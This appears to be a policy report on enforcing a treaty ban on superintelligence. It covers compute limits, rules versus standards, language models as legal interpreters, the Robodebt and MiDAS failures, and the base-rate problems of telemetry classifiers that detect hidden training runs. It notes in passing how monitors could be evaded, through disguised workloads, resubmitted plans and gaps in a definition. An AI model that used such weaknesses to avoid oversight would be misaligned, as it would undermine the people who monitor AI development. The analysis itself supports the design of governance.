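Scientists can object that having to apply would deter them even if officials approved every application. A university might want to train a model of crop diseases with 2×10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, which would take 64 H100s about nine days. Under the MIRI draft, the American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the run on site. If a run at the 10<sup>24</sup> limit costs a million dollars, this one costs about $20,000, and bringing in two inspectors might cost another $20,000. Many laboratories would shrink their experiments to stay below the approval threshold, and nobody would know what the larger experiments would have found.

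Supporters of the draft can reply that a monitored band burdens research less than a ban. The two versions of Evo 2 give some idea of the difference, since the small one would need approval and the large one would be illegal without an exception. Brixi and colleagues used the small version for several of their main analyses, but the large one was better at recognising damage to some kinds of regulatory RNA. Scientists seem to value the large version. According to Arc Institute's *Evo 2*, it received more than six million requests through one popular service in the year after its release, while the small one received more than two million.

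The reply works for projects above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, where supervised approval replaces a prohibition. It doesn't work for the crop scientists, whose run would have been legal without any paperwork if the draft had contained only the ban. The monitored band adds paperwork for them to help officials detect forbidden progress elsewhere.

The draft's presumption of approval would reduce that burden if it applied automatically to narrow models. A laboratory could submit its code and data, software could check them against the four conditions, and training could start the same day unless the check failed. Inspectors could visit a random sample of projects later. They would still have to approve each narrow model above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, but this is manageable for now because only a handful of biology models are known to be that large.

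## Fixed rules and open standards when a machine applies them

Many clauses in the MIRI draft depend on a word that somebody has to interpret. The technical agency can pause a run that shows "worrisome" capabilities or permit activities "deemed safe", and Article I forbids work that would "materially advance" towards superintelligence. Lawyers call such clauses standards. Other clauses give a number, which makes them rules. The difference, according to Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), is that lawmakers settle the content of a rule before anyone acts, whereas a court or official settles the content of a standard afterwards. For example, "no more than 50 kilometres an hour" is a rule, and "drive at a reasonable speed" is a standard.

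### When a rule is worth writing

Rules cost more to write, because somebody has to study the behaviour in advance and choose the limit. Standards cost more to apply, because drivers, lawyers and judges have to work out what is reasonable each time. Suppose a rule costs w more to write than a standard and saves s each time somebody applies it. After n applications, the rule is cheaper if

n × s > w

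If a rule costs $10 million more to write than a standard and saves $1,000 each time it is applied, it pays for itself after 10,000 applications. Rules therefore suit frequent behaviour such as driving, while a standard suits a situation that arises once in a decade.

Violations of a ban on AGI should be rare, but the monitor has to apply the definition to every large computing job, including all the legal ones. That volume favours a rule for ordinary jobs. A standard better suits the few jobs that resemble nothing seen before, but its meaning is usually settled only after somebody has acted. A court might then decide what counts as superintelligence after a company has built one, too late to prevent it. Courts also make standards clearer by deciding cases, so a successful ban would leave them few chances to do so.

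Kaplow separates the choice between rules and standards from the question of how detailed a law should be. A rule can be very complicated. Human inspectors need short rules, which are often crude, but software could apply a rule with thousands of conditions. Someone drafting a rule for an automated monitor can therefore make it fit the danger more closely, if someone can work out the conditions in advance.

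The philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained why nobody can work all of them out. General words have what he called open texture. They have a "core of settled meaning" and a "penumbra of doubt", as *Closing the Loop* (2026) recounts. A ban on vehicles in a park clearly covers cars, but it may or may not cover bicycles, toy cars or a tank on a war memorial. Rules have this problem too. In "no training run above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP", the number is exact, but people can still disagree about what a training run is, and most of the gaps in the MIRI limits come from nouns like this.

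### A command for every case

AI makes standards cheaper to apply. If a language model can judge a case for ten cents instead of $1,000, the rule in the example above must be applied 100 million times to recover its cost. Law & Liberty's *Rules, Standards, and the Era of Computation* argues that computing also makes standards less uncertain by helping people better predict how courts will apply them.

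Casey and Niblett (2017), in *The Death of Rules and Standards*, predict that lawmakers will no longer have to choose between rules and standards. Lawmakers would set a goal, and machines would translate it into a vast catalogue of simple commands, called micro-directives, for every possible situation. Casey and Niblett think this would combine the benefits of both without their drawbacks.

Under a ban on superintelligence, the law might forbid any training run that materially raises the risk of creating one. A developer would submit code, data and a description of the cluster to a machine, which might allow the run up to 4×10<sup>23</sup> FLOP but no reinforcement learning on programming tasks. The developer would know these limits before starting, and they would suit that particular project. This would solve the main problem with standards, which is that developers find out too late what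 is allowed.

However, a machine can learn which driving speeds are dangerous only because there are records of millions of accidents. No such records exist for superintelligence, so the figure of 4×10<sup>23</sup> would be a guess, even if it looked exact. A developer could also resubmit a plan with small changes until the machine approved it.

Another objection is that lawmakers sometimes choose vague words because they disagree. The United States and China might both sign a treaty against work that would "materially advance" towards superintelligence while meaning different things by it. A machine that issues commands has to pick one reading. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) lists this effect among the risks of using language models for interpretation. *Metis AI* (2026) argues that people settle the meaning of contested terms through continuing practice, and that no fixed definition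 can replace this. If the machine's reading favoured one country, the other might leave the treaty.

It isn't clear that vagueness wins much support anyway. In *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026) found that more ambiguous statements did not attract broader support in two large public discussions. Treaty negotiators may behave differently from the public, but a drafter shouldn't assume that agreement requires a vague clause.

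### How well language models interpret legal text

Making rules and standards easier to apply is only useful if the answers are right. The most encouraging evidence comes from contracts. In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) hid a negotiated term in a real contract and asked readers to predict it from the rest of the document. Lay people were right about half the time, practising lawyers 59 per cent, and language models 88 per cent. The models also did well on more than 100 other contracts.

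But when the parties chose something unusual, the models' accuracy fell to about 60 per cent. Arbel and Hoffman estimate that two-thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about how such deals work, and only a third from the specific wording. This is a bad sign for a monitor because its most important cases would be unusual.

Small changes in how a question is worded can also change a model's answer. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, gave 15 models 138 insurance disputes and asked about each in nine ways, for example "is John covered?" and "is John not covered?". Only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute produced the same judgement every time. GPT-4 did best, matching the majority of human respondents in 83 per cent of cases, but only with its best wording and a cut-off chosen using the human answers. Always answering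 "covered" would have matched the majority in 61 per cent.

These were old or small models, and some of the wordings would confuse people as well. *Speaking of Language* (2026) reports that leading models are less sensitive to framing than small ones, though they still sometimes give implausible answers. But *JudgeSense* (2026) tested 25 models on 880 items, each with two instructions that meant the same thing, and found that rewording reduced agreement on all four kinds of task, even after allowing for variation in a model's answers to an identical question. Within a single family of models, size didn't predict stability.

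Answers also change when companies update their models. Carissa Chen asked 16 commercial models 100 questions of interpretation, in more than 800,000 queries. According to Harvard Law School, she concluded that the same product might answer the same question differently a few months later. A ban enforced with such a product could change in meaning without anybody amending it, so the text would have to specify the exact model version and wording of its instructions.

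Models are also more consistent than people in that sympathy sways them less. Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. GPT-4o followed precedent regardless of how sympathetic the defendant seemed, whereas sympathy had slightly influenced the judges. Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, compared three models with lay people and legal professionals across about 50,000 decisions. The humans balanced law and justice, but models told to follow the law largely ignored justice, and models told to do justice disregarded the law.

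An automated monitor's rigidity is an advantage in enforcing a numerical limit, because a developer can't persuade the monitor to make an exception, but the same rigidity is a weakness in applying a standard. A model told to follow the text may enforce an overbroad definition that a human inspector would narrow in practice, and a model told to use its own judgment about what is dangerous may ignore the text.

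### Agreement among models

Taking a vote among several models corrects these errors only if the models make different mistakes. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three trained examiners and 26 models graded the same answers from the Thai bar exam. Where the marking rules were explicit, nearly all the examiners and models agreed. Where the rules did not cover a point, the examiners split between two coherent readings, while 22 of the 26 models came close to the majority's reading and none reproduced the minority's. A vote among these models would have been nearly unanimous even though the examiners disagreed.

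*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) found a similar result with cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Three models that graded legal reasoning agreed with each other far more than three human annotators did, but the models shared a grading pattern that didn't match the humans' judgments.

Monitors can also agree often simply because most cases are easy. According to *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), raw agreement overstates consistency when one label, such as "safe", dominates. If 999 of every 1,000 computing jobs are obviously ordinary, two monitors can agree 99.9 per cent of the time and still disagree about the one that needs scrutiny.

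Models are also unreliable at recognising which conditions call for judgement. *Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) gives the example of a firm that must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. Software can check the three days, but somebody has to judge what is "material". Rhodes asked four models to sort conditions by whether they needed such judgement. The models disagreed on 65 per cent of the conditions from the EU AI Act. On a set of operating rules for an AI agent, they tended to make the same mistake, treating matters of judgement as ones a fixed check could settle, which in a ban would mean that no person ever reviewed those conditions.

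Rhodes works for a company and mostly treated a model's labels as correct, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The study also concerns firms that face too many rules for anyone to sort by hand. A ban on AGI might have a few dozen operative clauses, so its drafters could decide for themselves whether a machine or a person should apply each condition.

Better drafting can make models more consistent. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) adapted 56 principles from Anthropic's constitution for Claude and asked five models whether real chatbot answers complied with them. For 20 of the principles, at least one model dissented in more than half of the cases. For the principle that an answer must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", at least one dissented in over 85 per cent of cases.

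The researchers then used software to rewrite some of the principles and tested one model using twelve methods of interpretation borrowed from law. One principle required an answer to "minimize overall threats to humanity". The rewritten version required it to "prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity". Disagreement fell from 0.413 to 0.033, where zero means complete agreement. But the new wording looks just as vague to a human reader. The researchers acknowledge that consistent answers may not match what the rule's author intended. A drafter who revised a clause until all the models agreed might only have found wording that they all misinterpret in the same way.

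Dong and colleagues offer a measure that can use people instead. Each rater decides whether a text permits a particular case. If a share x of the raters says yes, the disagreement score for that case is

4 × x × (1 − x)

The score is 0 if all raters agree, 0.36 if nine out of ten do, and 1 if they split evenly. Raters who can't decide count as half a vote each way. The average score over many cases measures the ambiguity of the text. If developers, inspectors and officials from rival governments all served as raters, drafters could find out which clauses the raters interpreted differently before a machine began enforcing one of the interpretations.

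Overall, the experiments support letting a language model flag suspicious cases under a standard, but not letting it stop a project on that basis alone. A sensible precaution would be to ask the model the same question in several wordings and send the case to a person whenever the answers differ.

### Robodebt

Ordinary software avoids the problem of unstable answers, but it can consistently apply the wrong test. Australia's government did this with Robodebt, a debt-collection scheme it expanded nationwide in 2016. By law, a person's welfare payments depended on their income in each fortnight, but the program divided annual income from tax records by 26 and assumed the person had earned that amount every fortnight.

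Suppose somebody earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. The program would spread the annual total of A$26,000 evenly, at A$1,000 a fortnight, and treat the person as having hidden earnings while on benefits.

The government claimed about A$1.76 billion from roughly 433,000 people on this basis and collected about A$751 million, according to the Federal Court judgment that approved a class-action settlement in 2021. In November 2019, the government had conceded in an earlier case that averaging alone could not establish a debt.

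The definition was wrong because the code applied a different test from the law. The arithmetic worked as designed, so testing the software against its specification would not have revealed the error. Lack of review then let the error spread. Staff had previously treated an averaged figure as a reason to investigate, and could ask employers for payslips. The new scheme left it to recipients to disprove the debt, sometimes years later, and increased the number of notices from about 20,000 a year to about 20,000 a week. Tribunals cancelled some debts, but the government didn't appeal those decisions and they weren't published, so the program kept running unchanged.

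A compute monitor would make the same kind of substitution if it estimated a run's total compute from chip-hours by assuming the chips were fully used. That estimate is good enough to justify an inspection, but it should not count legally as the developer's actual total.

### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced a system called MiDAS in October 2013 and for nearly two years let it issue fraud findings without human involvement. By law, a claimant committed fraud only by intentionally misleading the agency. MiDAS looked for discrepancies between what claimants and employers had reported, and sometimes created them by spreading a quarter's earnings evenly over its weeks, much as Robodebt did with annual income. It then sent claimants a questionnaire, often to an online account they no longer checked. If a claimant did not answer within ten days, MiDAS could record fraud by default.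 The penalty was up to four times the disputed amount, and the state seized wages and tax refunds to collect it.

When the state later reviewed 22,427 of the fully automated findings, it reversed 93 per cent of them. A wider review reversed about 85 per cent of some 40,000 automated findings and 44 per cent of some 22,600 that involved staff. In 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a lawsuit.

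MiDAS wrongly treated an unanswered letter as proof of intent to deceive, but correcting that definition wouldn't have been enough. Robodebt's designers could have written the right test into the code and collected the fortnightly payslips needed to apply it. Michigan couldn't have done the same, because no payroll record shows whether somebody meant to deceive. It needed a person to hear the claimant's side, so the lack of human review was the more basic mistake.

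The MIRI clause under which an unauthorised run over the limits "shall be assumed" to aim at superintelligence carries the same risk, because it also bases a finding of intent on a discrepancy in the records. The 44 per cent figure also suggests that adding people to a process does limited good if they mostly confirm the computer's result.

### Fair notice

Many legal systems require that people be able to find out what is forbidden before the state punishes them. American courts can strike down a criminal law as "void for vagueness" because, in a phrase that Dong and colleagues quote, "men of common intelligence cannot be required to guess" what a law means. The doctrine also protects people from arbitrary enforcement. In 1971, for instance, the Supreme Court struck down a Cincinnati ordinance against gatherings that behaved in an "annoying" way. The European Convention on Human Rights prohibits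 punishment without law, and its court requires criminal laws to be accessible and their effects foreseeable.

A treaty would mostly reach developers through national law, where these doctrines apply. A prison sentence for work that would "materially advance" towards superintelligence would be open to challenge, while one for an unlicensed run above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would be much harder to challenge. Stopping a computation isn't a criminal punishment, so the legal requirements may be looser, but a laboratory still needs to know before it rents the chips whether it will be allowed to finish a project.

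Governments might want to keep the monitor's criterion secret so that nobody can evade it, but that would be unfair to developers, who couldn't know what the law forbids. A learned criterion would have the same problem even if the government published it. Suppose engineers train a classifier on examples of dangerous and harmless projects, and the law forbids whatever it flags. Reading the classifier's billions of parameters wouldn't tell a developer what to avoid, and each retraining would change the law.

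Requiring the classifier to generate explanations for its decisions wouldn't fully solve this. In a lecture reported in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Eric Posner warned that the reasons in a model's output may not be what drives its decisions. A developer could therefore remove every feature named in the explanation and still be stopped.

The authority could give better notice by issuing binding answers in advance, like the individual commands that Casey and Niblett imagine. A developer who described a project honestly and received approval could then rely on that answer. The authority would have to record each application and limit resubmissions, or people could use the service to find the classifier's weak points.

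Secrecy is easier to defend for detection methods than for the rules themselves. Police can hide a speed camera as long as they publish the speed limit. A monitor could use undisclosed indicators, such as unusual patterns of electricity use, to decide where inspectors should look, as long as only a published rule determined whether the developer had broken the law.

### Three ways to divide the work

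In *From Principles to Rules* (2024), Jonas Schuett and colleagues place requirements for regulating advanced AI on a spectrum from high-level principles, such as "AI systems should be safe", to specific rules, such as an obligation to follow a particular test procedure. Rules are easier to enforce but can go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better but give less certainty. Schuett and colleagues recommend starting with principles under close supervision, because the risks are still poorly understood and developers are best placed to improve safety practices, and moving towards rules over time.

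That advice suits companies that are allowed to build advanced AI and must do so carefully. It suits a ban less well, because a developer who wants to break the ban can't be trusted to interpret a principle, and a machine enforcer needs something exact from the first day. But the reasons for distrusting early rules still apply, so a ban needs a way to correct a rule's mistakes in individual cases. A drafter could give the monitor a rule, a standard, or a rule that only pauses a run until people judge the run under a standard.

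| | Rule alone | Standard alone | Rule, pause, then human judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The monitor asks | Is the run above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP? | Is the run unreasonably dangerous? | Is the run above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP? |
| What the developer knows beforehand | The limit | Little, without an advance ruling | The limit, and roughly how officials judge exceptions |
| A harmless run above the limit | Stopped permanently | Probably allowed | Delayed |
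| A dangerous new method below the limit | Missed | Stopped, if the model recognises the danger | Missed, unless somebody reports it |
| The likeliest way to fail | Developers evade the definition | Models misread the standard together | Officials approve whatever the monitor decided |

A standard alone has an advantage in deterrence. Almendares and Gilbert (2021), in *Enforcement and Learning Under Rules and Standards*, argue that when a government fails to enforce a rule, people can easily tell, and some of them start breaking it. If a prohibited run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP went unpunished under a rule, everyone would learn that the monitor had missed it. Under a standard, others might assume officials had judged the run harmless and continue to comply. This advantage relies on developers not knowing what the monitor can see, and it doesn't outweigh the problems with notice and interpretation.

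The combined design is the most promising, because the machine only has to count and a mistaken pause does limited damage. A paused run can resume from its last checkpoint with little lost work. A million-dollar run that takes 29 days costs roughly $35,000 a day, so a five-day pause would waste about $170,000 of chip time, or less if the owner used the chips for something else. That is expensive for a university, and the authority should pay compensation if the monitor miscounted.

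Officials need a deadline for deciding on a paused run, since an indefinite pause would amount to a ban that nobody had decided to impose. The pause shouldn't lapse when the deadline passes, though, because a developer could then get a dangerous run approved by submitting it when the office was busy. A reasonable compromise would be to keep a run above the limit paused until somebody approves it in writing. If the decision was late, it would go automatically to a more senior body, and compensation would accrue each day.

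A language model could help cover dangers below the limit by referring suspicious projects to the same officials, but it would have no power to pause them itself. This would use the model's ability to detect things that no rule covers, while people who have to give reasons would still interpret the standard. Posner made a similar argument about close cases in court: "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it."

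The officials would also need their own evidence. If they saw only the monitor's summary, they would probably confirm most of its decisions, as Michigan's staff seem to have done. They should be able to read the code and the logs, question the developer, and check how the monitor arrived at its count before they see its conclusion.

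## False positives and false negatives when violations are rare

A run above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP is easy to pause once the monitor knows about it, but a developer who breaks the ban won't declare the run, so the monitor has to detect it among everything else that computers are doing. A false positive is a permitted activity that the monitor treats as prohibited, and a false negative is a prohibited activity that it misses. Researchers have begun to measure both kinds of error in small experiments. The error rates look low, but almost every site that the monitor checks would be complying with the ban, so even a low false positive rate would produce many false alarms.

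### Recognising training from outside

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, built a classifier to detect training from nine readings that NVIDIA chips already provide, such as power draw, temperature and memory use. The readings don't reveal the code, the data or the model. The researchers, one of whom works at MIRI, recorded the readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine models of chip. Of these, 867 trained a model, 352 used an existing one, and 185 did something else, such as rendering video or mining cryptocurrency.

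The classifier consists of 400 decision trees that vote on whether a chip is training a model. It classified 30-second windows of readings with 98.2 per cent accuracy. It correctly identified 98.9 per cent of training (its recall) and wrongly labelled 3.06 per cent of other work as training (its false-positive rate).

A simpler test, based only on how much arithmetic a program does for each byte it moves to or from memory, would have done much worse. The researchers tried 286 deliberately awkward set-ups that involved no training, and 101 of them fell within the range typical of training. The classifier does better because it also uses how the readings change over time.

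Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the power drawn by a single NVIDIA H200 with a probe around its supply cables. An inspector could own the probe and so wouldn't have to trust readings that pass through the operator's software. The researchers made 930 five-second recordings of ordinary work: 510 of training, 170 of inference and 250 of non-AI computing. Their classifier sorted these into the three classes with 97 per cent accuracy, even for AI models absent from its training data. Labelling every recording "training" would have been 55 per cent accurate.

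In both studies, detection weakened on some workloads that the researchers had disguised.

Neither study provides much evidence about scientific computing, which a monitor should not flag. Rahman and Tajdari included only 65 scientific runs and didn't test large data-processing jobs or AI services with many simultaneous users. Most of Gargiulo and Kulp's non-AI recordings show a single operation, such as sorting numbers or multiplying matrices, repeated for five seconds. Their inference recordings show models processing text but not generating any. Both studies used machines with at most eight chips, whereas the runs that concern governments most would use hundreds or thousands.

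The classifiers also detect training whether or not it is prohibited. A university's legal run of 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP and a secret run heading for 10<sup>25</sup> could look the same over any 30-second window. To tell them apart, the monitor would need data on how many chips were involved, how long they had been running and whether anyone had approved the run. A classifier trained on examples of current training methods might also miss an entirely new one.

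### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose that 100,000 sites have promised not to train any models, so any training there is a violation, and that 10 of them are secretly training anyway. The monitor checks each site once and raises an alarm if it detects training.

The base rate b is the share of sites in violation, here 10 in 100,000, or 0.0001. If s is the recall and f is the false-positive rate, the share of alarms that are real is

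bs / (bs + (1 − b)f)

The numerator is the share of all sites that are in violation and set off an alarm. The denominator is the share of all sites that set off an alarm, whether or not they are in violation. At Rahman and Tajdari's rates, the monitor would flag about 10 sites in violation and about 3,060 of the 99,990 compliant ones (3.06 per cent), so only about 0.3 per cent of the alarms would be real.

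Rahman and Tajdari report a figure of 97.4 per cent for the same quantity, called precision. The two figures differ because 62 per cent of the runs in the experiment were training, compared with 0.01 per cent of the sites in the example. A classifier's precision applies only where training is about as common as it was in the test. An official who read "97 per cent precision" and concluded that a flagged site was almost certainly in violation would be committing the base-rate fallacy.

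Lowering the false-positive rate would help much more than improving recall. Even a classifier that never missed a violator would find only 0.1 more violators on average, and it would still raise 3,060 false alarms. The classifier outputs a probability, so the authority can choose how high it must be to raise an alarm. If a stricter threshold reduced the false-positive rate to 0.1 per cent but also reduced recall to 70 per cent, there would be only 107 alarms, 7 of them real, but three violators would escape. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator looking for secret training to prefer a more sensitive setting that catches every run, even if it raises more false alarms.

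The problem gets worse if some sites are allowed to train small models. If 20,000 of the 100,000 sites did so, the classifier would correctly detect training at about 19,800 of them, but none of those alarms would be for a violation.

The number of false alarms also depends on what counts as one check. The 3.06 per cent rate applies to each 30-second stretch of readings, and there are 2,880 of these in a day. A chip doing nothing but inference all day would therefore set off about 88 false alarms. To avoid this, the monitor needs a rule for combining many stretches into one verdict on a site, such as requiring that most of them look like training. The example assumes that this verdict is wrong as often as the result for a single stretch. The true error rate could be much lower, but it may not be if the mistakes come from a few unusual programs that run all day.

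### The same problem in computer security

Intrusion detection systems, which search computer records for signs of a break-in, have the same difficulty. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) considers a small office whose computers produce a million records a day. It assumes two break-ins a day, each affecting ten records, so the base rate is 2 in 100,000. Even if a system caught every break-in, its false-positive rate would have to be about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. If it caught only 70 per cent of break-ins at the same false-positive rate, 58 per cent of its alarms would be real. At a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, no more than about 2 per cent would be real.

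Axelsson also considered how people respond to false alarms. He found no experiments on security staff, but studies of power stations, paper mills and large ships suggested that most operators stop trusting a device by the time half of its alarms are false. The compute monitor in the example would raise about 300 false alarms for every real one. Inspectors might soon close cases without looking at them, and a violator could then escape even though the classifier had flagged the violation. Robodebt's officials made the opposite mistake and treated a weak signal as proof.

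In published tests, Axelsson found that several systems had false-positive rates 10 to 1,000 times higher than his requirement allowed. A few came close, but he doubted that they would perform as well in practice. He suspected that the harmless background traffic in the largest test was too similar to the traffic the developers had used to build their systems, so a system could do well without encountering harmless activity that was new to it. The same doubt applies to the compute classifiers, because real data centres run many programs that neither study included.

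*Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) returns to this argument and urges researchers to analyse false positives as carefully as successful detections. For a compute monitor, the most useful result would be a list of the ordinary programs that trigger it. Drafters could then exempt those programs, and laboratories would know in advance that they might face an inspection.

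### Checking the same site again

The obvious remedy is to check flagged sites again and act only on those that set off the alarm every time. If the mistakes in each check are independent of those in the others, this works very well:

| Alarms required | Guilty sites flagged | Innocent sites flagged | Share of flagged sites that are guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.9 | 3,060 | 0.3% |
| 2 | 9.8 | 94 | 9.5% |
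| 3 | 9.7 | 3 | 77% |

Each extra check also gives violators another chance to escape. The chance that at least one of the ten violators has been missed is about 10 per cent after one check and 28 per cent after three. A developer whose runs the classifier recognised only 60 per cent of the time would have a 22 per cent chance of setting off all three alarms.

The larger problem is that the mistakes probably aren't independent. A weather centre runs much the same program every day, so if its readings look like training on Monday, they will probably look like training on Tuesday too. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons, distinguishes random errors from systematic ones in its *Safeguards Glossary* (2022). Averaging repeated measurements reduces random errors, which vary from one measurement to the next, but not systematic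 errors, which are the same every time.

Suppose that 1 per cent of the innocent sites run a program that always looks like training, and that the remaining false positives are random. About 1,000 innocent sites would then set off all three alarms, along with the ten guilty ones, so only 1 per cent of the flagged sites would be guilty, instead of 77 per cent. Even if one innocent site in a thousand ran such a program, the share would be only about 9 per cent.

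It therefore helps to use a different kind of evidence for each check. The two classifiers would be a poor pair because both rely on power use, so both might misclassify a simulation whose power use rises and falls like a training run's. Cloud bills are less likely to lead to the same errors, and *Governing Through the Cloud* suggests that cloud companies could also verify who the customer is. An inspector who reads the code has better evidence still. Code inspection would be a sensible third check for the 94 innocent sites that fail two independent checks, but using it as the second check for 3,060 sites would be expensive.

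### Proving that a detector is good enough

An authority might prefer to rely on one very accurate check. If it wants 90 per cent of alarms to be real, the formula gives

f = bs / (9(1 − b)) ≈ 0.000011

or about 1 in 90,000. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier has a false-positive rate nearly 2,800 times higher.

Showing that a detector is this accurate would be a large project. The chance that a detector with false-positive rate f raises no false alarms in n independent trials is (1 − f)<sup>n</sup>, which falls to 5 per cent when n is about 3/f. So if testers run n trials without a false alarm, they can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Drug companies use it to put an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that no patient had during the trials, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

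For a rate of 1 in 90,000, the rule requires about 270,000 trials with no false alarms. One false alarm would raise the requirement to roughly 430,000. The trials must also be independent, so testers couldn't just run one harmless program 270,000 times. They would need more distinct samples of harmless computing than there are sites in the example.

Existing tests fall far short of this. Even if Rahman and Tajdari's classifier had made no mistakes on any of the 65 scientific runs, the rule of three would only show that its false-positive rate for scientific computing was below 4.6 per cent. The authority could collect more evidence by running the monitor for a year or two without letting it stop anything. Every innocent site it checked would count as a trial, as long as inspectors found out what the flagged sites were doing.

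False negatives are harder to measure than false positives, because an undetected violation leaves no record. The authority would have to stage its own violations and count how many the monitor caught. By the rule of three, it would take 300 staged violations, all caught, to show that the monitor misses fewer than 1 per cent. That is feasible, but the result would apply only to the kinds of violation the authority thought to stage.

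### When an alarm justifies a stop

An alarm can justify action even if it is probably false. People leave a building when the fire alarm rings, although it is usually a drill or burnt toast, because leaving takes a few minutes and staying could be fatal. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that acting on every alarm takes a lot of resources when intruders are rare, while ignoring the alarms makes the system useless. The authority needs a rule for how likely a violation must be before the monitor intervenes.

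Let p be the probability that a site is violating the ban, given the evidence so far. Let C be the cost of stopping an innocent site and M the cost of missing a real violation. If the monitor stops the site, the expected cost of a mistake is (1 − p)C. If it does nothing, the expected cost is pM. Stopping is therefore better when pM is greater than (1 − p)C, which is the same as

p > C / (C + M)

If a false positive and a false negative are equally bad, the monitor should intervene when a violation is more likely than not. If a false negative is 99 times as bad as a false positive, the monitor should intervene when the probability of a violation is above 1 per cent.

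The table gives the smallest M at which the monitor should order a five-day pause of a million-dollar run. C is $170,000, the value of the chip time lost in the pause. The calculations use the ten violators among 100,000 sites and assume that repeated checks are independent.

| Evidence | Probability of a violation | Pause the site if a miss would cost more than |
|---|---|---|
| One check, no alarm | About 1 in 880,000 | $150 billion |
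| No check yet | 1 in 10,000 | $1.7 billion |
| One alarm | 0.3% | $53 million |
| Two alarms | 9.5% | $1.6 million |
| Three alarms | 77% | $50,000 |

Many supporters of a ban believe that missing a violation could lead to human extinction, so they might give M a near-infinite value. C/(C + M) would then be practically zero, and almost any suspicion would justify a stop. If M were $100 trillion, roughly what the world economy produces in a year, the monitor should pause every site, including those where it had checked and found nothing. Because the evidence would no longer affect the decision, the authority could shut down every site without paying for a monitor.

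The cost of missing a violation, M, should be the harm of a catastrophe multiplied by the probability that this particular violation leads to one. Using the full cost of the worst catastrophe for every violation would be a mistake, because the MIRI limit is deliberately low and most runs slightly above it would probably produce an ordinary model. If the probability is one in a million, a catastrophe worth $100 trillion gives an M of $100 million. At that value, a single alarm would justify a pause, but the monitor would leave unflagged sites alone.

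The one-in-a-million figure is a guess, and the result depends heavily on it. A probability of one in a thousand would give an M of $100 billion, enough to justify pausing every site the monitor hadn't yet checked. This is a good reason to write the required probability for each action into the text. Otherwise whoever configures the monitor will choose M, perhaps without realising it, by setting the alarm's sensitivity.

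A wrongful stop can also do far more harm than the loss of chip time. If the monitor closed thousands of innocent sites, governments might leave the agreement, and then nothing would prevent anyone from building a superintelligence. Part of the catastrophe counted in M therefore belongs in C as well. If the catastrophe is treated as infinitely bad, C and M may both be infinite, which would leave the formula undefined.

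### Smaller steps before a shutdown

The rule so far covers only the choice between stopping a site immediately and never stopping it. In practice, the monitor or the officials overseeing it could first take a cheaper step to learn more. Each step imposes a different cost on an innocent operator, so each requires a different probability of a violation to justify it. The figures below are rough and assume that a missed violation costs $100 million.

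| Step | Cost to an innocent operator | Required probability of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for records | $1,000 | 0.001% |
| Send inspectors | $20,000 | 0.02% |
| Pause the run for five days | $170,000 | 0.17% |
| Cancel a million-dollar run | $1 million | 1% |
| Seize 1,000 H100s | $31 million | 24% |

On these numbers, one alarm justifies a pause, but cancelling a run takes two independent alarms, and even two don't justify seizing the chips. A pause isn't always the best response to a single alarm, though. Pausing all 3,060 innocent sites would cost their operators about $520 million, while sending inspectors first would cost about $61 million and asking for records about $3 million. Cloud companies could take some of these steps, since *Governing Through the Cloud* proposes that they enforce rules, for instance by restricting a customer's access to computing.

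Because a request for records doesn't prevent harm by itself, it is useful only if there is still time to take a stronger step, which depends on the speed of the cluster. On 1,000 H100s, a run needs about 29 days to reach the limit. If the monitor detects the run in its first few days, inspectors can investigate for a week while the run is still well below the limit. This answers most of the argument from a near-infinite M, because a short delay adds very little risk if the run can't become dangerous before the investigation ends.

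With 100,000 chips, the same run would take seven hours, so the monitor should pause a suspicious run on a cluster of that size before investigating it. This wouldn't cause many wrongful stops, since few sites have so many chips. The text could therefore base the order of pausing and investigating on a cluster's speed, which the monitor can calculate from the register of chips.

An enforcement step is reversible only if its effects on people can be undone. A paused training run can resume from a checkpoint, but a hospital that loses its diagnostic system for an afternoon can't undo the delays to patients' diagnoses. For a site that provides live services, the monitor could block new jobs and leave existing ones running until somebody has visited the site.

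### How nuclear inspectors set their goals

The IAEA has long had to look for rare violations with imperfect measurements. It bases its goals on a "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material for which it can't rule out that someone could make a bomb. This is 8 kilograms for plutonium and 25 kilograms of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium. A significant quantity is a proxy like the FLOP limit, but it has a firmer basis because physicists know roughly how much material a bomb needs.

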